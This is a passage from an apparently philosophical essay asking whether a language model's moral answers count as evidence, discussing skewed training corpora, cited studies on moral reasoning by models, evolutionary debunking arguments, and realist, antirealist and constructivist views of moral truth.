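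Readers can ask the model for its reasons and judge those. A skewed corpus doesn't make a sound argument for free childcare any weaker, and a reader who accepts the argument after checking its premises is no longer relying on the model's authority. Checking arguments this way is probably the best protection available, but the corpus also influences which arguments a model offers, so a reader who sees only the good arguments for one side may judge each of them correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

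Training can also make weak arguments sound better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for arguing well about moral dilemmas from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The paper warns that this training may select for how arguments sound, and reports that it made models more decisive but also more pliable. Readers also cannot reliably recognize a model's moral reasoning when it is unlabelled. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people identified whether a human or a language model had written a justification more often than chance would predict, but less than 75 percent of the time.

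### If there are no moral truths

The numerical example assumes that p is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. That assumption is disputed for moral claims. Vavova is careful to say that Cohen has reason to worry if we suppose there is a fact of the matter.

Suppose first that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, as robust moral realists hold. Klenk (2017), in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, describes the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that such truths would have played no part in the evolution of our moral beliefs, so we would be unlikely to know them. If Street is right, people would have written much the same moral texts whatever the moral truths were. Any given corpus would then be equally likely whether a moral claim was true or false, and no model's moral answer would be evidence for any moral claim.

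But that conclusion does not need a training experiment. Baras (2020) argues in *No need to get up from the armchair* that philosophers can assess arguments of this kind without empirical research. The conclusion also applies equally to the people who wrote the corpus and to the reader deciding whether to trust the answer, so it is not a special problem for language models. A realist who believes that careful reflection brings people closer to moral truth can reject Street's argument, but then has to ask which corpora contain more careful reflection.

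If there are no moral truths, the corpus has none to track, and a moral answer can't be mistaken in the way that a baking temperature can. But the answer can still rest on factual errors, or conflict with the model's other answers, which Elga's test would detect without assuming any moral truths. And a user who wants help applying their own values has reason to object if the model applies someone else's, even if neither set is correct.

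Constructivists take a position between these two. They hold that moral truths exist but depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, such as after reflecting with full information. On that view, what people have written after thinking hard about a question is evidence about the answer, and a corpus that represents more of these people is better evidence than one that represents few. Scripted news would still be weak evidence, since its writers wrote what they were told to. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss how such metaethical questions affect attempts to give AI systems good values. They favour a parliamentary approach, which shares influence among rival moral views instead of relying on only one.
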